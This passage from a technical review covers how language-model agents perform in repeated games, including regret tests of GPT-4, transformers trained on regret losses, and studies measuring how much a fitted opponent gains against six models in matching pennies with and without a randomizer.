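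In another test, the losses alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did better than the standard algorithms when given the full history, and much worse when given a summary. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) also studies how the form of the history affects agents, in routing games. A tester should therefore give the agent its history in the same format it will receive in actual use.

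GPT-4 also did well on the alternating sequence that defeats follow-the-leader, because it recognized the pattern. It did worse when the researchers added noise to the pattern, and when they waited for its stated probabilities before assigning a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. In both cases, neither test could rule out regret proportional to the number of rounds for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Hedge's guarantee would have held in the second case, since the opponent used only the current probabilities.

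Park and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind these models, to minimize regret directly. The trained transformers had sublinear regret on the sequences where GPT-4 failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) shows that training on external regret can lead to smoothed fictitious play, a randomized form of follow-the-leader closely related to Hedge. An optimizer can manipulate this rule in some games. The paper proposes training on swap regret instead, which leads play towards a correlated equilibrium. Its theorems cover a very simple single-layer network, so they don't show that a full language model would learn either rule.

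### Exploitability in language models

An agent's robustness is better supported by the failure of an opponent trained to exploit it than by low regret on a test sequence. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, in a game called Trust-and-Split. The smaller model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger one. GPT-5 nano was exploitable in a similar way. Both target models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results may not hold when they reason for longer.

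The researchers also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, which produced behaviour similar to tit-for-tat. A new opponent trained against these agents learned to cooperate, because cooperation was its best response. This is promising, but again the evidence is only that a search failed to find an exploit.

The most recent figures come from *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which tested six models in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. For each prompt, the study used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure what that action earned. It repeated the test after giving the models a randomizer. The table shows the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

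| Model | Without randomizer | With randomizer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |

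Without a randomizer, all six models were predictable enough for an opponent to profit. The randomizer reduced the gain for every model, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna the remaining gain could be due to chance. But by the study's calculations, an opponent that knew each model's exact probabilities might still gain up to 14.3% against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 18.5% against GPT-6 Luna with the randomizer, so the test doesn't establish that either model is safe. This analysis was defined after the replies had been read, which makes it more exploratory than a test planned in advance.

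The fitted opponent chose one action per prompt, so it exploited each model's existing habits. An opponent that planned over many rounds, as the optimizer does in the three-action game, might find weaknesses that this test can't detect.
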